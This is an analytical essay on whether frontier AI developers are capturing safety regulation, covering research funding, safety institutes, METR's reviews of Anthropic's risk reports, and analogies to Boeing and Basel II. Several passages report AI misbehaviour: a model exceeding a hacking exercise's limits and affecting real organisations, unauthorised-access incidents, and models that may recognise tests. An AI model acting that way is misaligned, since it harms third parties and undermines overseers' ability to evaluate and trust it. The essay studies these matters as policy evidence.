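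Companies' research funding could affect what regulators look for without changing any researcher's opinion. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) reports that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI help pay for the AI Safety Fund, which supports research on evaluating frontier models, and that Meta gives university researchers grants for new tests. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can support people who already agree with them. Suppose 50 researchers study weapons risks and 50 study discrimination, and a company pays for assistants and computing power for the first group. Even if all 100 keep their opinions, officials who follow the research will read more about weapons.

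Government testers also depend on developers for access to models. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) explains that the institutes Britain, the United States and Japan set up in 2023 and 2024 had no regulatory powers. The British and American institutes got early access through good relations with the companies, and officials who will need access again have a reason to stay on good terms with them. Araujo and colleagues suggest leaving regulation to other agencies so that closeness to developers does less harm, though they add that an agency that both tests and regulates might write better-informed rules.

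Shared vocabulary is weaker evidence of industry influence than it may seem. Britain created a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. The new name sounds like industry language, but it came eight months before Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework. Officials and companies were attending the same meetings and reading the same papers, so a shared term doesn't show who learned it from whom.

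### What 17 interviews found

Kevin Wei interviewed experts to find out which channels of influence they considered important. He spoke with two people with experience on congressional staffs, five researchers, six people from American civil society and four from European and British think tanks. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes each, and one was with a group. Wei showed the experts a table of possible channels, asked what was missing and then asked which mattered most in AI policy. Two co-authors separately classified the answers.

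| Channel | Interviews that named it, out of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies promote their own safety policies as a model for regulation |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Academic capture | 10 | Company money and computing power steer research |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold facts about models and training data |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to technical experts and like to be near famous executives |
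| Media capture | 7 | Companies pay for sponsored content or co-host media events |

Agenda-setting matters most in determining which risks regulators look for. One interviewee said workshops for policymakers let companies frame which harms are important. The former congressional staffer said companies like to fight "in the technical weeds", and compared this to debating the military with the military's own statistics. A British policy expert added that a technical debate shuts out groups with a stake in what is really a political question.

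The interviews offer less support for cognitive capture itself. Nobody suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry as bank regulators had with banks. The loyalties interviewees did notice were mostly to political parties or, in Europe, to national companies. Most did not think industry had captured American AI policy at all. The clearest example of influence through status worked against the catastrophic view of risk. An expert at a research organisation said that executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside experts as outdated and tell policymakers that the real "builders" of AI are not afraid of it. Officials who deferred to these executives would look for fewer dangers.

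Interviews are a sensible way to study influence that happens over dinner and leaves no public record. They show what people close to policymaking believe about that influence, but can't show that a dinner changed a decision or that agenda-setting is stronger than donations, which only four experts called important. Agenda-setting may be easier to notice. The table of channels may also have prompted answers that people would not otherwise have given. The sample was small and not random, and Wei and colleagues deliberately asked about harmful influence, leaving out cases where industry improved a policy.

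### Safety tests as an argument against regulation

Yew and Judge argue that developers can influence the regulatory agenda through six technologies and practices that companies present as protective. Encryption, decentralised data processing and synthetic data can help a company escape existing rules. Open-source releases, evaluations and automated alignment (using AI to make AI behave well) can steer future rules toward voluntary standards.

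Yew and Judge argue that a company describes its tests as rigorous, so its voluntary framework seems reliable, but also describes the science of testing as young, so detailed laws seem premature. In their account, governments and universities then help improve the tests, and their participation makes the company's framework look more credible. This process can continue indefinitely without producing a binding rule. Yew and Judge quote Dario Amodei's 2024 letter on SB 1047, which called the immaturity of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had made a similar point to the US government in 2023.

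A company can believe, without contradiction, that a test is good enough to catch an obvious danger but too crude to prove that a model is safe. Yew and Judge don't claim that the tests are useless or that anyone is lying. Their paper is conceptual and draws on company statements, laws and earlier scholarship. It has no sample and doesn't try to measure whether officials were persuaded.

California and New York have since passed binding laws, so claims that the science is immature did not prevent legislation. But both laws let developers choose the tests and thresholds, which is close to the outcome Yew and Judge feared. Their theory would be consistent with the absence of a law, a weak law, or a law based on company tests, but a strict law with thresholds set by government would count against it.

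### Who brings evidence to regulators

If developers influence officials through superior knowledge, one might expect their submissions to cite a lot of research. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, checked this in the comments that American agencies collect before they make rules or issue guidance. They gathered about 13,700 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, and kept 2,664 after removing very short comments, copies from mass campaigns and unreadable files. They then used a language model to extract the sources that each comment cited.

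Businesses cited less evidence than any other group except individuals. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a university comment of the same length cited nearly ten and a civil society comment about nine. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites. At least for public comments, these findings count against the theory of information capture, in which companies win by overwhelming an agency with technical material.

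Self-citation was also spread across types of organisation. More than half of the organisations studied cited their own work at least once, but 38 of them produced 55 percent of all self-citations. Those 38 included 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses and 9 universities. Preprints, which are papers that have not yet passed peer review, made up 64 percent of businesses' citations to their own research and 38.5 percent of universities'.

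Tran and colleagues think businesses rely more on their status and experience than on outside evidence. That would fit Kwak's account, but the study did not measure whether officials deferred to businesses. The "websites" category may include a developer's own technical reports, and the researchers ignored every attachment after the first, so the count may miss some of what companies supplied. A company that can explain its tests to an official in person also has less need to cite sources in writing.

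### From catastrophic risk to a list of tests

The first company frameworks covered help with weapons and signs that a model could act on its own. In November 2023, governments at the Bletchley summit in Britain signed a declaration that singled out misuse and loss of control of the most advanced models, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The new AI safety institutes tested models for hacking and for help with chemical and biological weapons. The EU Code then made it mandatory to assess similar risks, but not discrimination, and the White House chooses which models to review based on their hacking ability.

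Once regulators define risk this way, they stop counting some harms. Suppose a model wrongly rejects 100,000 job applicants because of their ethnicity. None of that harm counts under SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, because nobody is injured and no property is damaged. Job losses across an economy would not count either, however many people they affected.

This narrow focus has practical reasons. A laboratory can test whether a model writes working attack code, but whether a hiring tool discriminates depends partly on the employer and its data. Araujo and colleagues argue that specialised agencies are better placed to handle such effects, and the EU's AI Act regulates hiring software separately. Military use is missing partly because governments wanted it left out. The AI Act excludes systems used only for defence, which member states keep under their own control.

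This division of labour works only if the other agencies enforce their own rules. Philanthropic grantmakers interviewed by Wei and colleagues recalled that Facebook had allowed racially targeted housing advertisements, and said that enforcers had sometimes let technology companies break old rules for about ten years because they didn't understand what was happening.

Researchers have not neglected discrimination in the same way. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched for keywords in developers' technical documents and in papers from leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025. Discrimination and hate speech remained among the most studied topics, well ahead of malicious uses such as weapons and hacking. The gap was in mental health and the loss of human skills, which only 10 of about 18,000 papers in 2025 addressed. Keywords are a crude measure of attention, and the study did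 not cover jobs or the environment. But these counts are not what we would expect if company money had pulled researchers from discrimination to weapons. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that companies work on discrimination partly because the law already forbids it, in which case regulators are shaping developers' view of risk.

### The dispute over present harms

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI warned that their models were dangerous and needed independent testing. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press the companies seemed to want public favour and a say in the safety rules that apply to them. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

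Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that talk of threats to human existence draws attention away from dangers that already exist. Shoker named the environmental effects of data centres, mass surveillance, uncontrolled hacking incidents and war, where AI systems "are already used to kill people". Deepak P. (2024) had earlier warned in *AI Safety* that the language of safety could make harmful systems look respectable.

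Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Both companies defended their sincerity, but Shoker's complaint is about their priorities. A sincere company can still talk mostly about the risks that embarrass it least, and a developer is more comfortable discussing future superhuman systems than a current military contract.

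Hacking complicates the division between present and future harm. Shoker listed it among the neglected dangers, yet it is also one of the main things frontier tests check for. The July break-in at Hugging Face was an actual crime and also the kind of event that people worried about catastrophe had predicted. Better tests for hacking would serve people concerned about present harm as well as those concerned about future harm, unlike tests for biological weapons or discrimination.

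Many scientists came to see AI as a potential catastrophe independently of today's companies. The mathematician Norbert Wiener worried in 1960 about machines that people could not stop in time. In May 2023 Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most prominent AI researchers, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton had left Google only that month, but Bengio was a university professor. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, so the companies and many independent scientists agreed on this question.

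The industry is divided. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* argues that Washington had accepted regulation led by industry expertise, but also notes that large parts of the industry fought SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic harm. President Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" meant to help China, and David Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". If developers had captured the American government's beliefs, they had not persuaded the president. The lower-level officials who design the tests may still share the developers' view.

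### Telling captured belief from justified belief

Knowing that a belief came from an interested party does little to show whether it is true. It is more useful to separate three beliefs that people often hold together. The first is that advanced models could cause a catastrophe. The second is that officials should spend more effort on this risk than on discrimination, jobs or military use. The third is that developers' own tests are a good way to measure the danger. The first belief has considerable support from independent scientists, but someone can accept it and reject the other two. The third benefits developers most because it gives them influence over the rules. It also needs the most evidence, and an official who accepts it only because the first seems right has not examined that evidence.

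A justified belief should also change when the evidence does. Suppose a government institute ran its own trials and found, year after year, that models gave novices no useful help with viruses. If it moved staff to other risks, its original concern was probably a response to evidence. If its list of tests stayed the same, habit or company influence would be a better explanation. Outsiders can check this only if the institute publishes its findings, which CAISSI has stopped doing.

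Officials' willingness to act against a developer is weak evidence that they formed their view of risk independently. The Commerce Department officials who forced Anthropic's models off the market acted against the company's interests, but they could still have absorbed their idea of danger from Anthropic and its competitors.

Researchers could test for the influence of status more directly by giving officials the same risk assessment, telling some that a leading laboratory wrote it and others that a little-known university did. If officials ranked a danger higher when they saw the famous name, they would be deferring to status. Kwak doubts that experiments can isolate such motives in real regulatory decisions. This survey would only show how officials respond to a hypothetical case, but it would still be better evidence than counting shared words.

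Kwak also suggests giving someone inside an agency the job of arguing against its assumptions. At an AI institute, that person might ask why it tests for biological weapons and not for errors in military targeting, and the institute would have to answer with evidence. Outside criticism alone may not be enough. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan told the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that new financial practices were making the system less stable. A Federal Reserve vice-chair and a former Treasury secretary strongly criticised him, and the Federal Reserve did not change its policy.

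## The argument that only developers have the expertise

Officials who want to check their assumptions about AI need facts about the models, and the companies hold many of the most important ones. Economists call this information asymmetry: the regulated firm knows far more about its product than the regulator does. The main argument for letting developers write safety rules starts from it and has four steps:

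1. Good safety rules require detailed knowledge of the models.
2. Developers hold most of that knowledge.
3. Regulators can't acquire it in time.
4. Developers should therefore define safe practice, at least at first.

Someone can accept all three factual claims and still reject the conclusion, because the company that knows most about a risk isn't necessarily the right judge of how much of it the public should bear.

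### Two proposals that rely on developers' knowledge

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways to write a safety requirement. A principle might require frontier systems to be safe and secure, while a rule might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities using a particular protocol. Rules are easier to enforce and make clear what companies must do, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but take more resources to enforce.

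Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles. They assume that people understand the risks poorly and that many safety practices are new. They also assume that developers are best placed to invent better practices, while regulators have limited expertise and access. But they assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, so they want regulators and outside bodies to closely monitor how companies apply the principles. Governments would urgently build their own capacity, and the requirements would probably become more specific over time.

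One proposal is for developers to draft their own safety frameworks and for someone else to assess them. Schuett and colleagues think regulators are better at judging whether a company's practice is adequate than at writing detailed rules. California and New York let developers choose their own safety practices but don't require anyone outside the company to judge whether a framework is good enough.

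Dean Ball proposed a different arrangement in 2025, before he worked for OpenAI. Under *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the government would authorise private bodies to certify developers that chose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from tort suits (claims for compensation) over their customers' misuse of their models. The private bodies could compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance.

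Ball's argument is based largely on how fast AI changes. He estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves by about 400 percent a year and expected any expensive ability to cost a tenth as much within roughly 12 months. Developers also update their models almost weekly, and thresholds that lawmakers wrote for one generation of models missed the reasoning models that came next. He doubted that a central regulator could adapt fast enough, and preferred oversight of whole companies to oversight of individual models.

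Even under this proposal, a private body rather than the developer would decide whether the developer had met a "heightened standard of care". Ball included safeguards against a race to the bottom, but a developer that can choose its certifier has a reason to look for a lenient one, as banks did with credit rating agencies. The liability protection would also mean fewer lawsuits, and because people who sue a company can often make it hand over internal documents, outsiders would learn less about what developers knew.

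### Knowing a risk and accepting it

An official can require companies to report break-ins or protect whistleblowers without knowing how models are trained, but prescribing a test takes more technical knowledge. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. An official who didn't know about this problem might require a test that a model passes only because it recognises that it is being tested.

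Deciding how much risk to accept is a different task from estimating it. Suppose Company A and a regulator agree that a new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a disaster that would cost the public $500 billion. The expected harm is $500 million, and Company A would earn $200 million from the release. If the company is worth $50 billion, it can't lose more than that however much it owes, so its expected loss is $50 million. On average, it gains $150 million from the release. Unless customers benefit by more than $300 million, society as a whole is worse off on average.

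Company A and the regulator would disagree about this release even though they agree on every technical fact. More expertise would not settle the disagreement, and letting the company's best engineer decide would not change what the company stands to gain.

In practice, estimating a risk is hard to separate from deciding how much risk to accept. Nobody can measure a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that has never happened, so an expert has to decide how cautious to be where evidence is missing. A cautious expert might estimate 1 in 200, and a confident one 1 in 10,000. A regulator who sets the limit on risk but takes the estimate from the developer therefore lets the developer make much of the decision.

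### What developers know and what outsiders have found

Developers have information that others can't see, such as training records, internal test results and unreleased models. They also employ many of the people who know how to interpret it. A law can compel a company to share the information, but the government would still have to hire or train people who can interpret it.

A company can also hold information that it hasn't examined properly. Anthropic had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did, to find the three incidents of unauthorised access that it disclosed in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts that contained evidence of a fourth incident. Anthropic had held this evidence since January, but staff found it in August only because they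 were gathering material for METR, the American evaluation organisation. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Government testers have made discoveries too. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a hacking exercise in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that the model's actions affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did then. Officials were skilled enough to detect the behaviour but had not contained it. The episode therefore supports public testing, but it also shows that governments have much to learn about doing it safely.

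METR's work in 2026 gives a better idea of whether outsiders lack skill or access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found faults in the survey without needing to build a frontier model. It objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

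METR has also run short of resources and access. In June, METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Mythos 5 and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities without developing more hard tasks. When the next version came out in September, METR (2026) had ten business days to test it and relied mainly on background knowledge and on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic didn't pay for the work, but it could review and edit METR's summary.

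METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In a June progress report, METR (2026) said that the depth of access let it put an upper limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. Part of the expertise gap therefore comes from companies' decisions about what to share, and a legislature could change those decisions.

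### METR's reviews of Anthropic's August report

In its August risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend, was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

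They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to base a rule on those methods, because a test is not much use if it gives the same reassuring result whether the danger is high or low.

Anthropic's internal version of the report contained examples that the public version left out, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An official who read only the public report would probably have trusted the monitoring too much. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's review but made no redactions. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept its conclusions.

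Anthropic then announced on 15 October that it was giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and office space. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic gave up its veto over the publication of their risk analysis.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But with access to extensive private data, METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public report said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below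 two and described a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

The public can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That may be a good safety reason, since instructions for faster AI research could make a dangerous race worse. The redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered without seeing what Anthropic removed.

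Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgements. Research on how people might lose control of AI is young, and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could simply verify. If METR's reasoning depends on evidence that only METR and Anthropic can see, other researchers can't correct its mistakes, and officials can't easily turn what it has learned into a rule for other companies.

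Another critic, Gyges (2026), doubts that METR is independent enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. METR has still criticised Anthropic, so these ties haven't silenced it, though an evaluator without them might have been harsher. Gyges's objection about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic granted the access voluntarily and can withdraw it.

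### How long "at first" lasts

Amodei defends a leading role for developers as a "race to the top", in which a frontier company can raise the whole industry's standard by showing how to build AI responsibly. The spread of safety frameworks after 2023 gives this argument some support, because no legislature had designed anything similar.

A company that can raise its own safety standard can also lower it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces part of an exchange in which the critic Nathan Calvin objected that version 3 of Anthropic's policy had abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if the company couldn't show that the risks were under control. Amodei replied that the company needed flexibility. He may have been right, since a pause by one developer could hand the lead to a less careful one, but the people exposed to the risk had no part in the decision.

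Letting developers write the first rules is safest when the arrangement has an end date and someone else is learning to take over. Aviation and banking show the risks of regulators depending on companies for decades.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, has long let manufacturers' employees check aircraft designs on its behalf, reasoning that the manufacturer knows its aircraft best and that the agency can't employ enough engineers to check everything. Similar reasons come up in the AI debate. By the time Boeing developed the 737 MAX, a few dozen FAA staff were overseeing about 1,500 Boeing employees doing these checks.

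The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots. Boeing first designed it to move the horizontal stabiliser, part of the tail, by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, then increased the limit to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change but that key certification engineers did not. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor set off MCAS on each of two flights. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

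An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks on it were adequate. In 2020, a House committee criticised the conflicts of interest in having Boeing employees do the FAA's work, citing a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of responding employees in that role said they had perceived undue pressure.

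Boeing had the expertise, but the FAA did not have enough of its own to know which of Boeing's judgements to question, and Boeing had commercial reasons not to draw attention to them. Delegation does not always end this way, since American airlines had an excellent safety record during decades of it. Congress kept the system after the crashes, but in December 2020 it passed a law that requires the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf and forbids companies to interfere with those employees' work.

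An AI regulator that delegated now would be in a weaker position than the FAA was. The FAA had experienced engineers, detailed safety standards and the power to refuse certification, and it still missed the change.

### Basel II and banks' own risk models

Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that the owners bear losses before depositors do. Basel II, an international agreement, let banks use their own models, with supervisors' approval, to estimate how risky their loans were. If a bank's model halved the risk weight of a €100 million loan, the capital required could fall from €8 million to €4 million. Regulators expected the banks' detailed knowledge to produce more accurate requirements. But banks could use the capital they saved to support more lending, so they also had a reason to report low risk.

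In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied the results in Germany, which introduced the system in 2007. German banks moved their loans to the new approach in stages, so the economists could compare loans under banks' own models with loans still under the standard approach. They found that the banks' models underestimated default rates by about 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Loans under these models required less capital than the others but defaulted more often.

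The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew about the added risk. They seem to have had the expertise regulators were counting on, but they did not use all of it in the figures that set their capital requirements.

The cost of building a risk model is mostly fixed, so many small banks stayed with the standard approach. The large banks that adopted their own models needed less capital and expanded their lending at the expense of small banks. The rule therefore both weakened capital requirements and entrenched large banks.

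The closest equivalent in AI is a law that lets developers choose their own risk thresholds and tests. But AI regulators would find it harder to detect underestimated risks. Thousands of borrowers default every year, so economists could compare the banks' predictions with actual defaults. A developer that puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 when it is 1 in 100 may look right for many years.

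Banking reforms agreed in 2017 limit how much a bank can lower its capital requirements by using its own risk models. The models can't reduce its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5 percent of what the standard approach would give. An AI law could similarly let developers design better tests while the government sets a minimum for every company's framework. The minimum would need regular revision, and a poor one might make companies spend money on tests that no longer matter.

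### Getting the expertise without giving up the decision

In 2025, Thomas Metcalf reviewed remedies against capture in AI regulation. Governments can learn from developers in several ways while keeping control of the rules, but each has drawbacks.

Mandatory disclosure is the most direct answer to information asymmetry. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act, a developer could remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from its published reports, but it would have to describe and justify what it removed, keep the information for at least five years and send the Commerce official an unredacted copy. If such a rule had covered Anthropic's August report, the official would have seen the examples that worried METR. The drawbacks are the burden of writing reports and the danger of a leak, since one government office would hold several companies' most sensitive secrets.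 Disclosure also achieves little if nobody in that office can interpret the reports.

Governments would need their own testing capacity. If a government paid 100 specialists $400,000 each, roughly what Anthropic offers for some entry-level jobs, it would spend $40 million a year on salaries. Computing power would cost extra, perhaps much more than the salaries. The sum is small for a national government but large for an agency whose civil servants earn far less, and other departments may resent the exception. Public testers are also exposed to politics, as the recent turmoil at the American evaluation centre shows. Britain's experience with Mythos 5 shows that a badly contained test can itself do harm.

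Neutral funding would let outside evaluators work without depending on the companies they assess. If the money came from a fee on those companies, the fee would have to be compulsory, as with a FINRA-style body, and an independent board could distribute it. But whoever appoints the board would gain influence over which dangers get attention, and the companies may pass part of the fee on to consumers. Charitable donors can provide money sooner, though they have their own priorities.

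Publishing records of meetings is much cheaper. Officials would list whom they met, what documents they received and what the companies asked for. Critics of the EU's Code of Practice lacked such records of the developers' workshops. But a company may not describe a weakness in its model if competitors and hackers can read about it the next day, and lobbyists may have their important conversations at private dinners instead. Officials could publish sensitive minutes after a delay, or release a summary that records each request without the technical details.

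Seats for public-interest groups help address how much risk people are willing to accept, which better testing can't determine. A patients' group might tolerate more risk for faster medical research, while a civil rights group might object to a harm developers had not thought to measure. Legislators would have to decide which groups speak for the public, and that choice will always be open to dispute. The groups would also need paid technical staff. Without them, two volunteers could face a dozen company specialists and end up lending legitimacy to a decision they had little chance to influence. More participants would also slow the process.

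The FRONTIER Act's independent verification organisations would combine several of these remedies. To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, and it would have to report its sources of funding. The largest developers would have to give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and it would have to disclose in its report anything that had limited its work. It would send the report to the developer and the Commerce official at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit the official's copy first. These provisions would give verifiers the legal standing that METR lacks at Anthropic.

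A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to have unacceptable risks, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a reason to be strict, which counteracts some of the pressure to please the developers that hire them. But the threat works only if someone discovers the failure, and a lenient verifier could go years without a disaster that exposed it.

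The bill's requirements for independence and expertise could also conflict. Many of the people who can assess a frontier model have worked for a developer, have friends at one or hope for a job there. If officials exclude all of these people, they may find nobody competent to license, but if they exclude none, the industry could end up verifying itself. Officials could require a waiting period before verifiers' staff take jobs with developers, but they would have to offset that restriction with higher salaries.

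Even a skilled and independent verifier should not have to decide how much danger the public will accept. A legislature could ask verifiers to estimate the risk, with its uncertainty, and have a public body that does not profit from the release set the limit. Officials would then have to say openly what chance of mass death they would tolerate, which would be politically difficult. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did something similar in 1986, when it set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of accidental death for people living near a plant.

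## What counts as proof of regulatory capture

Anyone who says that industry has captured a rule is comparing it with a rule that doesn't exist, the one officials would have written without industry's influence. Engstrom (2013), in *Corralling Capture*, notes how hard this comparison is, because people can present almost any policy as good for the public. Carpenter and Moss therefore ask anyone alleging capture to do three things:

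1. Give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's.
3. Show that the industry deliberately acted to bring this about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

The claim "Rules should help people" would fail the first step because nothing could count against it. One that would pass is "Outsiders should test any model that might help a novice make a virus," because a critic could show that such tests catch nothing or cost more than they are worth.

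Another option is to take the public interest from the law itself. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests comparing an agency's actions with the statute's purpose. This works for the EU's Code of Practice, which is supposed to explain the AI Act, but not for SB 53, because a captured legislature would have written industry's wishes into the statute. A critic of SB 53 therefore has to choose a goal and defend it, and people disagree about the goals. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different ones, though preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews.

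Showing that a company benefited from a rule is not enough to prove regulatory capture. Stigler thought that researchers should infer a regulation's true purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss cite the economist Roger Noll's objection that every regulation makes somebody richer, so a search for winners will almost always find some. In 1992, the economist W. Kip Viscusi observed that large firms stopped asking for changes to American limits on workplace cotton dust once they complied, and he presumed that they valued the limits as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule can also last because the public supports it or because American laws are hard to change. The same caution applies to a frontier developer that stops objecting to a safety law after complying with it.

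Carpenter and Moss accept that their test may miss some real capture, but they think false diagnoses are much more common. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board's control of entry to the airline business comes closest to passing, but even there they find the proof that airlines caused the policy "elusive".

### Strong and weak capture

Capture is weak if the rule is still worth having despite industry's influence, and strong if it isn't. Weak capture can involve more influence than strong capture. Suppose a rule would bring benefits of 100 at a cost of 10, and industry influence destroys 60 of the benefits. The public still gains 30, so capture is weak, even though the rule has lost most of its value. If another rule would bring benefits of 12 at a cost of 10, and influence destroys 3 of the benefits, the public loses 1 and capture is strong.

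Engstrom explains that strong capture might justify abolishing an agency or making Congress take back the agency's powers, while weak capture calls for better-designed agencies or changes to how courts review them. He is very sceptical of reforms that depend on a claim of strong capture.

Even strong capture doesn't always justify deregulation. If an industry has weakened a rule until it is useless, repealing it gives the industry the rest of what it wanted. Moss and Carpenter suggest replacing the agency or the rule in such cases, as the US Interior Department did with its offshore drilling regulator after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. If lobbying removed the audits from SB 53, that is therefore an argument for restoring them, but not yet for repealing the law.

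### What each kind of evidence can prove

The table ranks six common kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest. They can help show that policy changed and that industry caused the change, but none of them can establish what the public interest is.

| Evidence | The most it can show | One way it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of meetings | Who had access | Officials may meet a company often because they are investigating it |
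| Lobbying spending | How much a company cares about the outcome | A company may spend most when it is losing |
| Matching text | That two documents may share a source | Both writers may have used a stock phrase |
| Changes between drafts | When a rule changed, and in which direction | Drafters may ask for too much at first, expecting to retreat |
| Internal documents | What a company wanted, or why an official agreed | Lobbyists may exaggerate their success to please whoever pays them |
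| Comparison with a similar case without the influence | Whether influence changed the result | The two cases may differ in some other way |

Meetings and spending rank low as proof of capture because, as the legal scholar Cary Coglianese writes in The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, "Lobbying is observable; influence is not." Influence means that officials did something they would not otherwise have done, and a company can spend $10 million lobbying for a decision that the regulator would have made anyway.

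Matching text is more specific evidence, but it can still mislead. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned lobbying paper on the Code's second draft, asks to limit checks on copyrighted datasets to "reasonable efforts". The third draft used that phrase for those checks, but lawyers use it so often that the drafters could easily have chosen it themselves. An unusual expression or a copied mistake would be better evidence.

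Internal documents are most useful when they come from the regulator. A company's memo can show what the company wanted, but an official's note from the time might give the actual reason for a change.

Judging whether companies captured a rule's drafters requires comparing the companies' success with that of other groups. Suppose companies and civil society groups each request 100 changes to a draft and each get 30. A report that described only the companies' 30 changes would make the drafters look captured, even though they had treated both groups alike. If civil society groups had got only 5, the difference would need explaining, but the explanation might be that the companies asked for smaller changes.

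A regulator that regularly does what industry wants may not be captured, because industry and the public may want the same thing, as in the 1927 radio decision. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014), Carpenter adds that officials may have good reasons for giving weight to particular features of a firm.

Researchers may also miss capture if they look only at formal rules. Engstrom worries more about smaller decisions, such as whether to bring a case, than about American agencies' formal rules, which the agencies have to make fairly openly. For AI, the smaller decisions would include which developers the EU's AI Office investigates and which verifiers get an American licence. Such decisions leave no drafts to compare, and the public may never learn about a case that an agency chose not to bring.

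### Scoring the EU's discrimination clause

The second draft of the EU Code required companies to assess the risk of large-scale, illegal discrimination. The third draft made this assessment optional, as Google and Microsoft had asked.

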